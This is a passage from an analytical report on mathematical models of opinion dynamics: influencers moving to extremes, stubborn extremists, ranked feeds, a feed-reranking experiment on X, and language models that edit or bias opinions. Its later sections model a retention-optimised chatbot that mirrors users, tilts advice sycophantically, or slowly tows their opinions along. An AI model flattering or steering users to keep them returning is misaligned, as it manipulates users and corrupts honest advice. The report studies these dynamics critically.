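In this model, an influencer who starts with no followers is certain to gain some whatever position they take, because the closeness factor never reaches zero and the recommendation factor never falls below 0.1. The increase from zero to 0.18 is therefore not in itself evidence that any particular strategy works.

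An equal split of followers among five influencers would give each a share of 0.20. The newcomer finished slightly below this, and the other four averaged 0.205. Those four drifted towards the average opinion of their followers rather than towards an extreme. Helfmann and colleagues describe this as a very simple strategy for keeping followers attached.

This does not show that the newcomer's strategy was worse. The others had a head start of five units of time, and the newcomer may still have been growing when the run ended. The reported average of 0.10 is consistent with that, since steady growth from zero to 0.18 would average 0.09. A longer run might have taken the newcomer past 0.20.

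The preprint reports no run in which the same newcomer enters at the same time but stays at the centre, which is the comparison that matters. It also reports none in which the newcomer drifts towards their followers as the other influencers do.

Helfmann and colleagues chose the influencer's destination and speed by hand rather than searching for the best path, and they call the result a simple strategy. They state the problem of maximising an influencer's followers over time, but report solutions only for opponents who try to keep the newcomer's following small. The run therefore does not show whether an influencer who was free to choose would go to (1.5, 1.5), stop halfway or never leave the centre.

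How an optimised source behaves also depends on its goal. In later work, Zimper and colleagues had a leader minimise its squared distance to all 99 followers in a noisy Hegselmann-Krause model. Most followers ended up in a single cluster, whereas two clusters became more distinct when there was no leader. Followers ignore a leader whose opinion is beyond their confidence bound, so the leader has to get close to their opinions before it can shift them. The opinion scale is a circle and so has no extremes, but the study does include a run without the leader for comparison, which the newcomer study lacks.

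### Why the move may have worked

The table below, calculated by hand from the switching formula and not taken from the simulation, gives some idea of what the missing runs would show. The calculation assumes the eight groups of the first run, all equally large, with the four influencers at (±1, ±1). It places each person where the pulls of their medium and influencer balance, ignoring the crowd and the noise. The third column is the newcomer's closeness factor averaged over the population. The last column includes the recommendation factor and gives the rate at which an average person would switch to the newcomer when η is 1.

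| Newcomer's position | Newcomer's followers | Average closeness | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre | half from each medium | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| (1, 1), at a medium | all from that medium | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| (1.5, 1.5), beyond the medium | all from that medium | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| (1.5, −1.5), equally extreme, no medium nearby | half from each medium | 0.13 | 0.013 |

If only closeness counted, the centre would be the best of the four positions, because it is never very far from anybody. With the recommendation factor included, a newcomer at (1, 1) with a following from one medium recruits more than five times as fast as one at the centre with a mixed following. Moving further out to (1.5, 1.5) halves the rate reached at (1, 1). A newcomer at the other corner, which is just as extreme but has no medium nearby, recruits at a third of the rate at the centre.

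The arrangement of the population changes the figures but not the main result. If everyone instead sits in one of two tight camps at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the rate is 0.024 at the centre, 0.50 at (1, 1) and 0.25 at (1.5, 1.5). The influencer still attracts more recruits by moving from the centre to a camp, but fewer by moving beyond it.

The same calculation suggests that a newcomer who stayed at the centre would do reasonably well. If nobody left, a rate of 0.039 would bring in about 18 per cent of the population over five units of time, and a rate of 0.024 about 11 per cent. Some people would leave, so the final share would be lower, but still far from zero.

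The extreme position is easier to defend as a way to keep followers than as a way to win them. Followers move with their influencer, so a newcomer who goes beyond the medium also moves them further from rival influencers. When the recommendation factors are equal and a follower who reads the upper-right medium chooses an influencer again, the chance of staying with the newcomer is about 39 per cent if the newcomer is at the centre, 43 per cent at (1, 1) and 48 per cent at (1.5, 1.5).

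But the chance of keeping a reader of the other medium falls from 39 per cent at the centre to 22 per cent at (1.5, 1.5). Averaged over both audiences, the chance is slightly higher at the centre, at 39 per cent against 35 per cent. The extreme position keeps followers better only for an influencer whose following comes mainly from one side, and the recommendation factor makes such a following easy to build.

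These snapshots cannot replace a run of the simulation, because the population keeps moving during a run. The first row also assumes that a newcomer at the centre keeps an evenly mixed following, but an early imbalance could grow. Still, the snapshots suggest that the newcomer gained followers mainly by moving towards a medium's readers, and that the last part of the move, from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), may have slowed recruitment.

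### Two ways to stop the newcomer

Helfmann and colleagues next asked how others could limit the newcomer's success. In one run, a sixth influencer enters at the same time as the newcomer. A computer searches for the path for this rival that minimises the newcomer's average following, with a penalty for abrupt changes of position. To keep the problem manageable, the rival's velocity may change at only three chosen times. In another run, the upper-right medium makes the counter-move instead.

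| Run | Newcomer's average share | Newcomer's final share |
|---|---|---|
| No counter-move | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Rival influencer | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Upper-right medium | 0.06 | not reported |

Helfmann and colleagues note that the rival does better by moving alongside the newcomer and taking followers away than by moving in the opposite direction. In this model, an influencer can therefore gain followers by moving to an empty, extreme part of the opinion space, but loses most of that gain when another influencer follows.

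Any sixth influencer would probably cause part of the fall, since an equal split among six gives each about 0.17 instead of 0.20. The final share of 0.04 is so far below 0.17 that the rival's path must matter too. A run with a sixth influencer who stays put would show how much.

The medium's best move is from the upper-right corner to the lower-right one (by symmetry, the upper-left would do equally well). A medium cannot take followers from an influencer, because people never exchange one for the other, so it can only draw its readers away from the newcomer's destination. The success of this move supports the switching-rate explanation, because the newcomer's destination was equally extreme in both runs, but its average share fell by about 40 per cent once the medium was no longer pulling people towards the same corner.

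### What the result depends on

Some features of the model favour the newcomer for reasons that have little to do with extremism. Everyone must follow exactly one influencer, even if they find none of them attractive. Shares therefore always add up to 1, and the newcomer can gain followers only by taking them from other influencers. A lone influencer would have a share of 1 at every position, so no position would be better than another.

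It also matters that influence fades gradually with distance. If people switched only to influencers within a distance of 1, a newcomer at (1.5, 1.5) could still recruit someone at (1, 1) but no one at the centre. Helfmann and colleagues mention that, without media, a sharp cutoff on both kinds of influence can produce stable clusters around the influencers, but they do not report how a newcomer would fare among those clusters.

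The key run also uses a single combination of strengths, speeds and starting opinions. With c at 4, influencers are the dominant influence on a person's opinion. With η at 1, followers leave slowly enough for the newcomer to pull them a long way. Helfmann and colleagues say that they did not explore the range of parameters and strategies, and that they aimed to show this kind of analysis is feasible.

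They also acknowledge that theirs is "still an idealized model" and do not claim that it describes opinion shifts in real social networks or realistic human opinion formation. No observational data or controlled experiments validate it, and they suggest testing the strategies in large field experiments on social media. Their conclusion is nevertheless worded more strongly than the run allows. They write that influencers who move to extreme positions "gain more followers and more attention", without specifying what "more" is compared with.

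### The runs that would settle it

The missing comparisons need no new theory. The team has released its program, written in the language Julia, as *Implementation of the model for the paper "Modelling opinion dynamics"* (2023). Anyone could repeat the newcomer's run with everything else unchanged and only the following differences:

- The newcomer stays at (0, 0). This is the basic control, and it would show how much of the 0.18 comes from the move.
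- The newcomer goes to (1, 1) and stops there. If this wins more followers than (1.5, 1.5), the advantage lies in joining a camp, and going beyond it is a mistake.
- The newcomer goes to (1.5, −1.5), which is equally far from the centre but has no medium nearby. If extremism itself attracts followers, this should also beat staying at the centre.
- The newcomer goes to (1.5, 1.5), and then stays at (0, 0), with the recommendation factor set to the same constant for everyone. If the advantage of moving disappears, it came from the imitation of a platform's algorithm.

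A search for the newcomer's best path would go further by letting the followers' behaviour determine where the influencer ends up. The hand calculation suggests that this would be close to a medium, but it leaves out the effect of drawing followers away from rivals over time, which could push the best path further out.

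## What produces extremism in related models

In the influencer run, the newcomer reached the far corner because Helfmann and colleagues sent it there. In other opinion models, extreme positions spread because extremists are more certain than everyone else, because a persuader leads people towards the extremes in small steps, or because people move away from views they dislike. A result that depends on one of these mechanisms is weak evidence about a system that lacks it.

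A model that fixes the source's position by assumption can show how people react to an extreme source. To show that a system tuned for retention would become extreme, a model also has to derive the source's position from an objective, such as keeping followers.

### Certain extremists and uncertain moderates

In 2002 Deffuant and co-workers introduced the *relative-agreement model*, in which, unlike in their basic rule, two people's opinions need not shift equally. Each person has an opinion and an uncertainty, which together define a range around that opinion. A speaker's influence depends on the fraction of the speaker's range that overlaps the listener's. A very certain speaker has a narrow range, which can fit entirely inside an unsure listener's, so the speaker can sway the listener without being swayed in return.

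Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* (2004), recount what happened when they added extremists to this model. They placed a few very certain people at each end of a scale from −1 to 1 and spread less certain moderates evenly between them. The runs had three kinds of outcome, depending mainly on how uncertain the moderates were at the start:

- *Central convergence*: the moderates gather in groups near the middle, and the extremists barely influence them.
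- *Double extreme convergence*: the moderates split into two groups, and each moves to one end.
- *Single extreme convergence*: almost all the moderates move to the same end.

The 2004 paper introduces a simpler variant with the same three outcomes. A listener with opinion x and uncertainty u who meets a speaker with opinion x′ and uncertainty u′ updates both numbers:

$$x\leftarrow\frac{x+g\,x'}{1+g},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{u+g\,u'}{1+g},\qquad g=e^{-\left(\frac{x-x'}{u}\right)^2}$$

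The weight g falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap between the two opinions grows relative to the listener's uncertainty. Suppose a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.2 meets an extremist at 1 with an uncertainty of 0.05. The weight is 0.50, so the moderate moves to 0.33 and its uncertainty falls to 0.82. When the extremist is the listener, the weight is practically zero, so the extremist barely moves. If the moderate's uncertainty were 0.5 instead, the moderate would move by less than 0.02.

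Deffuant and colleagues ran this variant with 100 moderates and five extremists at each end. They summarised each result with an indicator that is near 0 if the moderates stay in the centre, near 0.5 if they split between the two ends, and near 1 if they all go to one end.

| Moderates' starting uncertainty | Outcome | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | central | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | double extreme | 0.53 |
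| 1.2 | single extreme | 0.83 |

They call single extreme convergence the most surprising outcome, because both ends started with the same number of extremists. Since the set-up is symmetric, chance must decide which end wins. Only double extreme convergence is polarising in the sense of driving people apart. Single extreme convergence produces a near-consensus at one extreme.

The extremists win because they are certain. If the very certain people were at the centre instead, unsure people would move there under the same equations. Deffuant and colleagues have some evidence for assuming that extremists are more certain. In psychology experiments on group discussion, the most extreme members were usually more certain than the others, and when they were not, the group did not shift to the extreme. The model gives similar results. In one run, ten very unsure moderates all followed a single certain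 extremist. In another, the extremist was only slightly more certain than the moderates, and the group settled near its original average.

The modellers choose the extremists' positions and how certain they are. The extremists gain nothing by attracting followers and would hold the same positions without them.

### Radicals as constant signals

In 2015 Hegselmann and Krause extended their own rule to radical groups, charismatic leaders and other *constant signals*, meaning speakers whose opinion never changes, often called stubborn agents. Zheng and Porter (2026) review several models with stubborn agents in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*. In one by Xie and co-workers, which has no confidence bound, a committed minority of about 10 per cent of the population was enough to convert the majority.

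Under a confidence bound, more radicals do not always win more people. For example, three people start at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a confidence bound of 0.24, while one radical stays at 1. At first, only the person at 0.8 can hear the radical. The influence of the other two slows this person's move towards the radical enough to keep them in contact with both sides. By the ninth round, all three can hear the radical directly, and they then approach 1.

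With two radicals at 1, the person at 0.8 moves to 0.85 in the first round. The person at 0.6 is now 0.25 away, slightly too far for either to influence the other. So the two people on the left settle at 0.55, and the radicals win over only one person.

The radicals' position is an assumption, as in the relative-agreement model. A stubborn speaker at 0.5 would pull people within reach towards 0.5 by the same process. But the example shows that an extreme source can lose people by pulling its nearest listeners too fast. A source that chose its own position could avoid this.

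### Leading people outwards in small steps

Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, worked out how an agent should post to change the opinions of people with a confidence bound. The best strategy, which they call nudging, is to stay at a distance of ε from the target, the furthest point at which the target still listens, and keep moving as the target follows. An agent with a fixed extreme position usually changes nothing.

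Suppose the target is at 0.3, the confidence bound is 0.2, and the target moves halfway towards any opinion within the bound. An agent who argues for 0.9 from the start is 0.6 away and has no effect. An agent who starts at 0.5 moves the target to 0.4, then goes to 0.6 and moves the target to 0.5. After five such meetings the target is at 0.8 and can hear someone at 0.9. (This leaves out the target's other contacts, who might pull the target back.)

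Whoever runs the campaign sets the agent's goal, which can be to shift the average opinion or to raise or lower the spread of opinions. Nudging can serve any of these goals, so it can move people to an extreme or away from one, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer extremes.

A controller who must show everyone the same opinion faces a harder task. In *Optimal Opinion Control* (2014), co-written by Hegselmann, the controller adds one opinion per round to a population that follows the Hegselmann-Krause rule. The controller aims to get as many people as possible into a target interval after a set number of rounds. Because everyone is shown the same opinion, one that draws people on one side of the interval closer may be out of range for people on the other.

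*What is the optimal way to lie?* (2025) removes this restriction by modelling a liar who can state a different opinion to each person but is penalised for departing from its true goal. If a person can be moved, the liar states the best opinion within that person's confidence bound, often at its edge. If the person is too far away for a lie to be worth the penalty, the liar states its goal honestly, since the person would ignore it anyway. When the penalty is small, the liar can bring the whole population to the goal. The liar resembles a chatbot with individual replies more closely than an influencer does, but its goal is still an assumption of the model.

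Fixed extreme sources can move people after all if the confidence bound does not apply to them. Zheng and Porter added two media with fixed opinions, M and −M, to the Deffuant model on a scale from −1 to 1. One time in ten, a person consults a medium instead of another person, and moves halfway towards it however far away it is. People are more likely to consult the medium on their own side. If the confidence bound between people is wide enough for them to form a single group, that group's position x changes roughly at the rate

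$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{0.1}{4}\left[M\tanh\!\left(\frac{5x}{2}\right)-x\right]$$

The tanh term is the probability of consulting the positive medium minus the probability of consulting the negative one. At x = 0 these probabilities are equal and the pulls cancel. If chance moves the group slightly in the positive direction, its members consult the positive medium a little more often. Close to the centre, the expression in brackets is approximately (2.5M − 1)x, so the group keeps moving in that direction if M is above 0.4 and returns to the centre if M is below it.

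In this model, more extreme media produce a more extreme group. With M at 0.5, the group settles at about 0.37. It never becomes as extreme as the medium because some members still consult the other side. In one simulation with M at 0.65, the population first drifted together, then polarised when a second large group formed on the opposite side.

Zheng and Porter exempt media from the confidence bound because mass media reach audiences of every opinion. Chen and Zaman apply the bound to their agent, which is why fixed extreme positions fail in their model. Whether an extreme source influences moderates therefore depends heavily on whether they keep listening to it. M stays the same whether half the population consults a medium or hardly anyone does, so the two media do not actively compete for an audience.

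### Repulsion in a ranked feed

Under the rules so far, people either move towards an opinion or ignore it. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, adds repulsion. On a scale from −1 to 1, people move towards online opinions less than 0.3 away, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from those at 0.9 or more. They divide their attention between people they meet physically, where only attraction operates, and a feed with ten places. A platform fills these places according to one of three display rules:

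- The neutral rule takes no account of opinions.
- The similarity-seeking rule favours posts close to the user's own opinion.
- The controversy-seeking rule favours posts about 0.8 away from it.

The population split into two hostile camps under all three rules. Opinions became most extreme under the neutral feed and least extreme under the similarity-seeking feed.

The mathematics explains this ordering. Once there are two equal camps at y and −y, people in the same camp no longer pull each other anywhere, and physical contact cannot bring the camps together because they are too far apart. Only posts from the opposing camp have an effect, and they push people outwards:

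$$\frac{dy}{dt}=2\lambda\eta\,p(y)\,y$$

λ is the share of attention that goes to the feed, η is the strength of repulsion, and p(y) is the share of the feed that comes from the opposing camp. The display rule affects the outcome only by changing p(y). The table uses Araújo's main settings, λ = 0.6 and η = 0.4. The second column applies when the camps are at ±0.6, roughly where they first form. The third column comes from the equation, and the last comes from simulations that stopped at time 80.

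| Display rule | Share of feed from the opposing camp | Time to go from ±0.6 to ±1 | Average extremism at time 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 2 | about 1.00 |
| Controversy-seeking | 99.8% | about 800 | about 0.95 |
| Similarity-seeking | 0.8% | about 850 | about 0.79 |

The controversy-seeking feed moves the camps apart fastest at first, taking them to ±0.9 in about five units of time. They are then 1.8 apart, much further than the 0.8 that the rule favours, so the feed begins to show people their own camp instead, and movement nearly stops. The similarity-seeking feed slows the process from the start by showing people less of the other side. In the simplified equation, this only delays the outcome, because any feed that still shows some opposing posts eventually drives both camps to the ends of the scale.

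Without repulsion, the opinion-blind feed becomes the less divisive of the two. When people who move around little meet others only in person, they form about seven separate groups. Giving 20 to 30 per cent of their attention to an opinion-blind feed reduces this to between three and four, because the feed connects people who would never have met. A similarity-seeking feed preserves the fragmentation. A similarity-seeking feed can therefore protect against extremes or keep people divided, depending on how they react to views they strongly disagree with.

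The evidence for repulsion is contested, as Araújo acknowledges. Takács and co-workers found little sign of it in their experiment. In 2025, Tang and co-workers found support for it in data that followed adolescents over time, but the opinions concerned taste in clothing. In a field experiment by Bail and co-workers, Republicans who spent a month following a bot with liberal posts became more conservative, which fits repulsion. The change among Democrats was not statistically significant. In other field experiments, exposure to opposing views reduced hostility or had little effect.

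*Polarization on Social Media* reports weak evidence of repulsion, and only when opinions are very far apart. In a simulation based on its estimates, less personalisation led to less polarisation, the opposite of what Araújo's model gives with repulsion switched on. This suggests that Araújo's result depends on strong repulsion, which may be uncommon among real users.

The platform in this model has no opinion of its own and doesn't optimise anything. The extremes come from users' reactions to one another. Araújo presents the controversy-seeking rule as the rule of a platform that maximises engagement, but the model never measures how much people use the feed. The preferred distance of 0.8 is an assumption about what engages them. Araújo notes that real systems respond to users' behaviour rather than to distances between opinions.

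### The experiment that reordered people's X feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of posts in a feed affects users' hostility towards the opposing party, known as *affective polarisation*. This hostility can rise even if nobody's position on any issue changes. Their experiment, published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran on real users of X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign.

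Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. After three days without changes, the extension reordered the feeds of the treatment groups for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it moved polarising posts down. In another, with 529, it inserted polarising posts that matched the participant's political leaning. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order.

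The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) gives the detailed results. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. It is not known how long the effects last. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says they might fade or build up over time.

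This is good evidence that the content of a feed affects hostility, but it does not confirm Araújo's mechanism, in which people become more extreme after seeing the other side's opinions. Participants here grew colder after seeing hostile posts from their own side.

In the experiment, neither removing nor adding polarising posts significantly changed the number of daily sessions, the time spent on X, or the rates of reposting and liking. If such posts also kept people on the platform, removing them should have reduced use and adding them should have increased it. The repost rate rose from 0.52 to 1.07 per cent when the extension added polarising posts, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a further analysis, political posts received more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts received no more than moderate ones.

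These findings count against a simple link from extremism to engagement, but they are weak evidence about retention. The researchers told participants to use X every day, so the number of sessions may not show how often they would have returned by choice. In the second experiment, the treatment group also saw only 23 per cent more polarising content than the control group.

### Language models in the crowd

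*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to put a language model into an opinion model. It modifies the Hegselmann-Krause rule and divides people into three types. Some listen only to their neighbours, some listen to both their neighbours and the language model, and some adopt the language model's opinion. People who listen to both take the language model into account only if its opinion is within their confidence bound. The language model's opinion stays constant throughout a run, which Li and colleagues justify by arguing that individual users have a negligible effect on its output.

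A language model of this kind also sends a constant signal, which the researchers vary from −1 to 1 between runs. The population's average opinion followed that signal. In the benchmark series, a fifth of the population copied the language model's opinion outright. The spread of opinions was smallest when the language model was neutral and grew as it became more extreme. Some of that spread is built in, because the copiers hold the language model's opinion however extreme it is.

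Their best-known figure is that opinions were 38.6 per cent more diverse when everyone relied partly on the language model than when nobody used it. Diversity here means the standard deviation of opinions, which rose from 0.267 to 0.370, so the result could equally mean that the language model drove people apart. Both values are averages over eleven possible positions of the language model, several of them extreme, and eleven confidence bounds, so they do not show what a language model with any particular opinion would do.

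Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, replaced the assumed opinion with a measured bias. They asked nine language models to improve social media posts on contested topics, or to draft posts from short arguments, without changing the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

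The researchers then simulated a network in which an AI system edits what people see of one another's opinions. They used the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which has no confidence bound. Each person repeatedly averages their own original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of their neighbours, with weight 1 − λ. In the simplest version, the AI system turns an opinion x into

$$f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

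where ν is the opinion that it leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original survives. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" who always holds the opinion ν. If everybody has the same λ and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in the average opinion is the average effect of a single edit multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

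Suppose the average opinion is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, ν is 0.7, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. One round of editing shifts the average by 0.06. The multiplier is about 1.6, so the average eventually rises by nearly 0.1, to about 0.5. The shift grows because people pass on opinions that earlier edits have already changed, and the multiplier is larger when people hold on less to their original views. Simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users used Gemma 3's measured bias on abortion, with 60 per cent of users adopting its edits. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from one round.

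This shift doesn't necessarily make anyone extreme. In the simple version, every edit pulls an opinion towards ν, so if ν is moderate, people at both ends see more moderate versions of each other's views. A shared bias like this can move a whole society's opinions in one direction while reducing the differences between them.

The bias in the simulations is a fixed property of an existing language model, but a company can also introduce bias through the instructions it gives a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the stance of anti-abortion posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. Most of this difference depended on one of X's guidelines, to challenge mainstream narratives, and the bias that remained without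 it was not statistically significant.

The AI system's position is assumed in Li's model, measured in the network simulations, and partly a result of written instructions in the Grok audit. In all three, it does not depend on how many people keep using the system. Modellers have included such feedback for recommendation algorithms. *Innovation diffusion dynamics toward long-term behavioral shifts* (Piccinin, Tanelli and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model in which a recommender is a separate node in the network and chooses its output to maximise engagement.

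## One system and millions of users: what retention rewards in the model

In most of the models so far, the modeller chooses the source's position or gives the source a goal other than keeping its audience. To see where retention would lead, we can model one chatbot used by a whole population, assume a rule for who comes back, and work out which replies keep the most users. The answer depends mainly on which replies bring people back and on whether the chatbot shows everyone a *shared position* or gives *individual replies* fitted to each user.

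The derivations in this section are this report's own unless a source is cited. They are short enough to check by hand and represent each user as an opinion on a scale. They show what follows from a given assumption about users, but we need evidence to tell which assumption is right.

### One position for everybody

Suppose the chatbot holds a single position p on a scale from 0 to 1, and people come back only if p is within the confidence bound ε of their own opinion. With opinions distributed according to a density ρ, the share of users who return is

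$$R(p)=\int_{p-\varepsilon}^{p+\varepsilon}\rho(x)\,dx,\qquad R'(p)=\rho(p+\varepsilon)-\rho(p-\varepsilon)$$

The second formula gives the effect of a small move to the right. The chatbot gains the people at its right edge, p + ε, and loses those at its left edge, p − ε, so it should move towards the edge with more people. Neither the centre nor the ends of the scale have a special role in this comparison.

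The table gives the share retained in two populations when ε is 0.2. In one, opinions are evenly spread. In the other, 40 per cent of people are in the lowest fifth of the scale, 40 per cent are in the highest fifth, and the rest are spread evenly between them.

| Chatbot's position | Evenly spread opinions | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 30% |
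| 0.5 | 40% | 13% |

In the evenly spread population, every position from 0.2 to 0.8 does equally well. The ends do worst because half of the chatbot's range lies outside the scale. With two camps, the centre is the worst position in the table. The best is 0.2 (or 0.8, by symmetry), at the inner edge of a camp, where the chatbot reaches the whole camp and some of the people in the middle.

Under this rule, a chatbot at position 0 can never keep more users than one at position ε, however opinions are distributed. At 0 it reaches people between 0 and ε, and at ε it reaches the same people plus those between ε and 2ε. A chatbot at a pole can keep the most users if the chance of returning falls gradually with distance, but only if enough people are already at that pole. For example, let 60 per cent of people be at 0 and 40 per cent at 1, and let the chance of returning be e^(−d) at distance d.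 A chatbot at 0 then keeps 75 per cent of users, and one at the centre keeps 61 per cent.

Rewarding retention therefore moves the chatbot's shared position towards where many users are concentrated. This need not make the users more extreme. If all the users retained by a chatbot at 0.2 in the two-camp population moved to that position, their average distance from the centre would fall from 0.37 to 0.30, because most of them started further out.

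Published models of leadership also include leaders who adjust to their audience. *Recent advances in opinion modeling* (2016) describes leaders who try both to bring followers to a chosen opinion, which it calls radical behaviour, and to stay close to the followers' average opinion so as to keep influence over them, which it calls populistic. A source designed only to keep its audience would put all the weight on the second aim. In a simulation in *Mean-field selective optimal control via transient leadership* (2021), one group of leaders, the populists, would shift position to reach more people. Without outside intervention, most followers ended up close to the populists' starting position.

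Closeness to an average is only a rough substitute for retention, though. The average opinion in the two-camp population is 0.5, where the chatbot keeps the fewest people. In Helfmann and colleagues' model, influencers instead drift towards the average opinion of their current followers. A chatbot that started at 0.2 and followed this rule would settle at about 0.11 and keep 44 per cent, slightly fewer than if it had stayed at 0.2.

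A chatbot that starts in the centre may also never find a better position. Retention in the two-camp population is 13 per cent at every position between 0.4 and 0.6. A company that tested only slight changes around 0.5 would see no difference and have no reason to move the chatbot.

### Moving slowly enough to keep users

A chatbot could instead change its position over time and bring its users along. Let it move at speed v, and let each user within the bound move towards it at k times the remaining distance, where k is the strength of its pull. The distance g by which a user trails the chatbot then changes at the rate

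$$\frac{dg}{dt}=v-kg$$

The gap between the chatbot and its users settles at v/k. If v/k is below ε, users stay within range and the chatbot can keep moving their opinions along the scale. If it is above ε, they fall too far behind and stop responding to the chatbot.

With ε at 0.2 and k at 0.5, a chatbot can move at up to 0.1 per unit of time without losing its users. At a speed of 0.08, its users trail it by 0.16, which is within ε, so it keeps them. At a speed of 0.15, a user who starts alongside the chatbot at 0.5 falls out of range after about 2.2 units of time, having moved to 0.63.

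The speed limit exists only because of the confidence bound. Cicolani, Ouahab and Pignotti (2024), in *Opinion dynamics under common influencer assumption or leadership control*, study a leader who influences everyone, however far their opinions are from the leader's. This leader can steer the whole population to any chosen opinion by following a suitable path.

A chatbot that tows its users keeps them, but it gains new ones only by coming within range of more people. In the evenly spread population, a chatbot at 0.5 starts with 40 per cent of people. If it moves slowly to 0.8, it keeps them and reaches everyone above 0.7, which brings its share to 70 per cent. Continuing from 0.8 to 1 would make all its users extreme but wouldn't add any.

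The chatbot could gain even more users, in fact the entire population, by starting at 0.2 and moving slowly to 0.8. It could then lead everyone back to the centre without losing a user. It gains users by moving through the range of opinions they hold, so a source can gain followers on its way to an extreme even if the extreme itself doesn't attract them.

These examples ignore users' influence on each other, which could pull some of them out of range. Including that influence makes planning a path much harder. *Optimal Opinion Control* found its campaign problem "extremely difficult" even with very few people and only ten rounds.

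### A separate reply for each user

Now let the chatbot give each person a different reply. Write q(x, r) for the probability that a user with opinion x returns after a reply that expresses opinion r. With N users, the best average retention in the two cases is

$$\text{shared: }\ \max_{p}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(x_i,p)\qquad\qquad\text{individual: }\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{r_i}\,q(x_i,r_i)$$

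When one position p has to serve everyone, pleasing one camp can mean losing the other. In the two-camp population, the best shared position keeps 47 per cent of people. Individual replies can keep them all, because the reply to one user does not limit the reply to another.

Recommender systems, which choose posts, films or products for each user, have the same structure. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that when the goal is to maximise total relevance across all users, the best solution is to rank items for each user independently.

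A chatbot that can give each user a different reply therefore doesn't need to hold the same position with all of them. It can support a tax in one conversation and oppose it in another, so the question of which pole it will drift towards may have no answer.

The split into separate problems is exact for a single round of replies. Over longer periods, users talk to each other, so a reply to one person can affect whether their friends return. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models a recommender whose users are socially connected. Opinions clustered more when the recommender took only engagement into account. The paper proposes using the social network to counter this clustering.

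Replies tailored to individual users can also converge on one position. In one version of the model in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, the liar starts by telling people different things, but once they agree among themselves, it tells them all the same thing. A chatbot that fitted its replies to each user's opinion would likewise take the same position with everyone if its users came to agree.

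### If people return to a mirror

If people are most likely to return after a reply that matches their own opinion, the chatbot retains each user best by mirroring them, so r = x. Its pull on each user, k(r − x), is then zero, so it doesn't move anyone directly.

The chatbot can still slow down other influences by taking up users' time. Suppose users spend half their discussion time with it, and this halves the pull of other people. Under a bounded-confidence rule without noise, opinions then follow the same path at half the speed and end in the same groups. If people also change their minds at random, the variance of opinions within a group doubles, because it is inversely proportional to that pull. The typical spread becomes about 41 per cent wider, which is a modest increase in disagreement that doesn't shift opinions in any particular direction.

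Mirroring has a stronger effect if agreement makes people more certain. In the 2004 variant of the relative-agreement model by Deffuant and co-workers, a listener who hears their own opinion from someone else keeps that opinion, but their uncertainty moves halfway to the speaker's. Suppose a user has an uncertainty of 1.2 and a chatbot repeats the user's opinion with an uncertainty of 0.05. After one exchange, the user's uncertainty falls to 0.625. The weight the user gives to someone whose opinion is a distance of 1 away then falls from 0.50 to 0.08. The user's opinion hasn't changed, but people who disagree now have much less influence on it.

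A chatbot can also lean towards users only part of the way. In a model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI system advises two users who lean in opposite directions. It sees a noisy signal of the truth and tilts its message towards each user's leaning. Users expect some tilt and discount the advice accordingly. In simplified notation, the results imply that the distance between the two users' estimates changes on average by

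$$w\,(2u-D)$$

where D is the initial distance, w is the weight that users give to the advice, and u is the amount by which they underestimate the tilt. Take D = 2 and w = 0.5. If the users judge the tilt correctly, the distance shrinks from 2 to 1, because both learn from the same signal. If they underestimate the tilt by 0.3, it shrinks only to 1.3. They move apart only if u is greater than 1, which is half the initial distance.

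A sycophantic chatbot can therefore bring people's views closer together, though less than an honest one would. It drives them apart only if its advice, even after users discount it, is more extreme than the views they already hold.

### If people return to an overshoot

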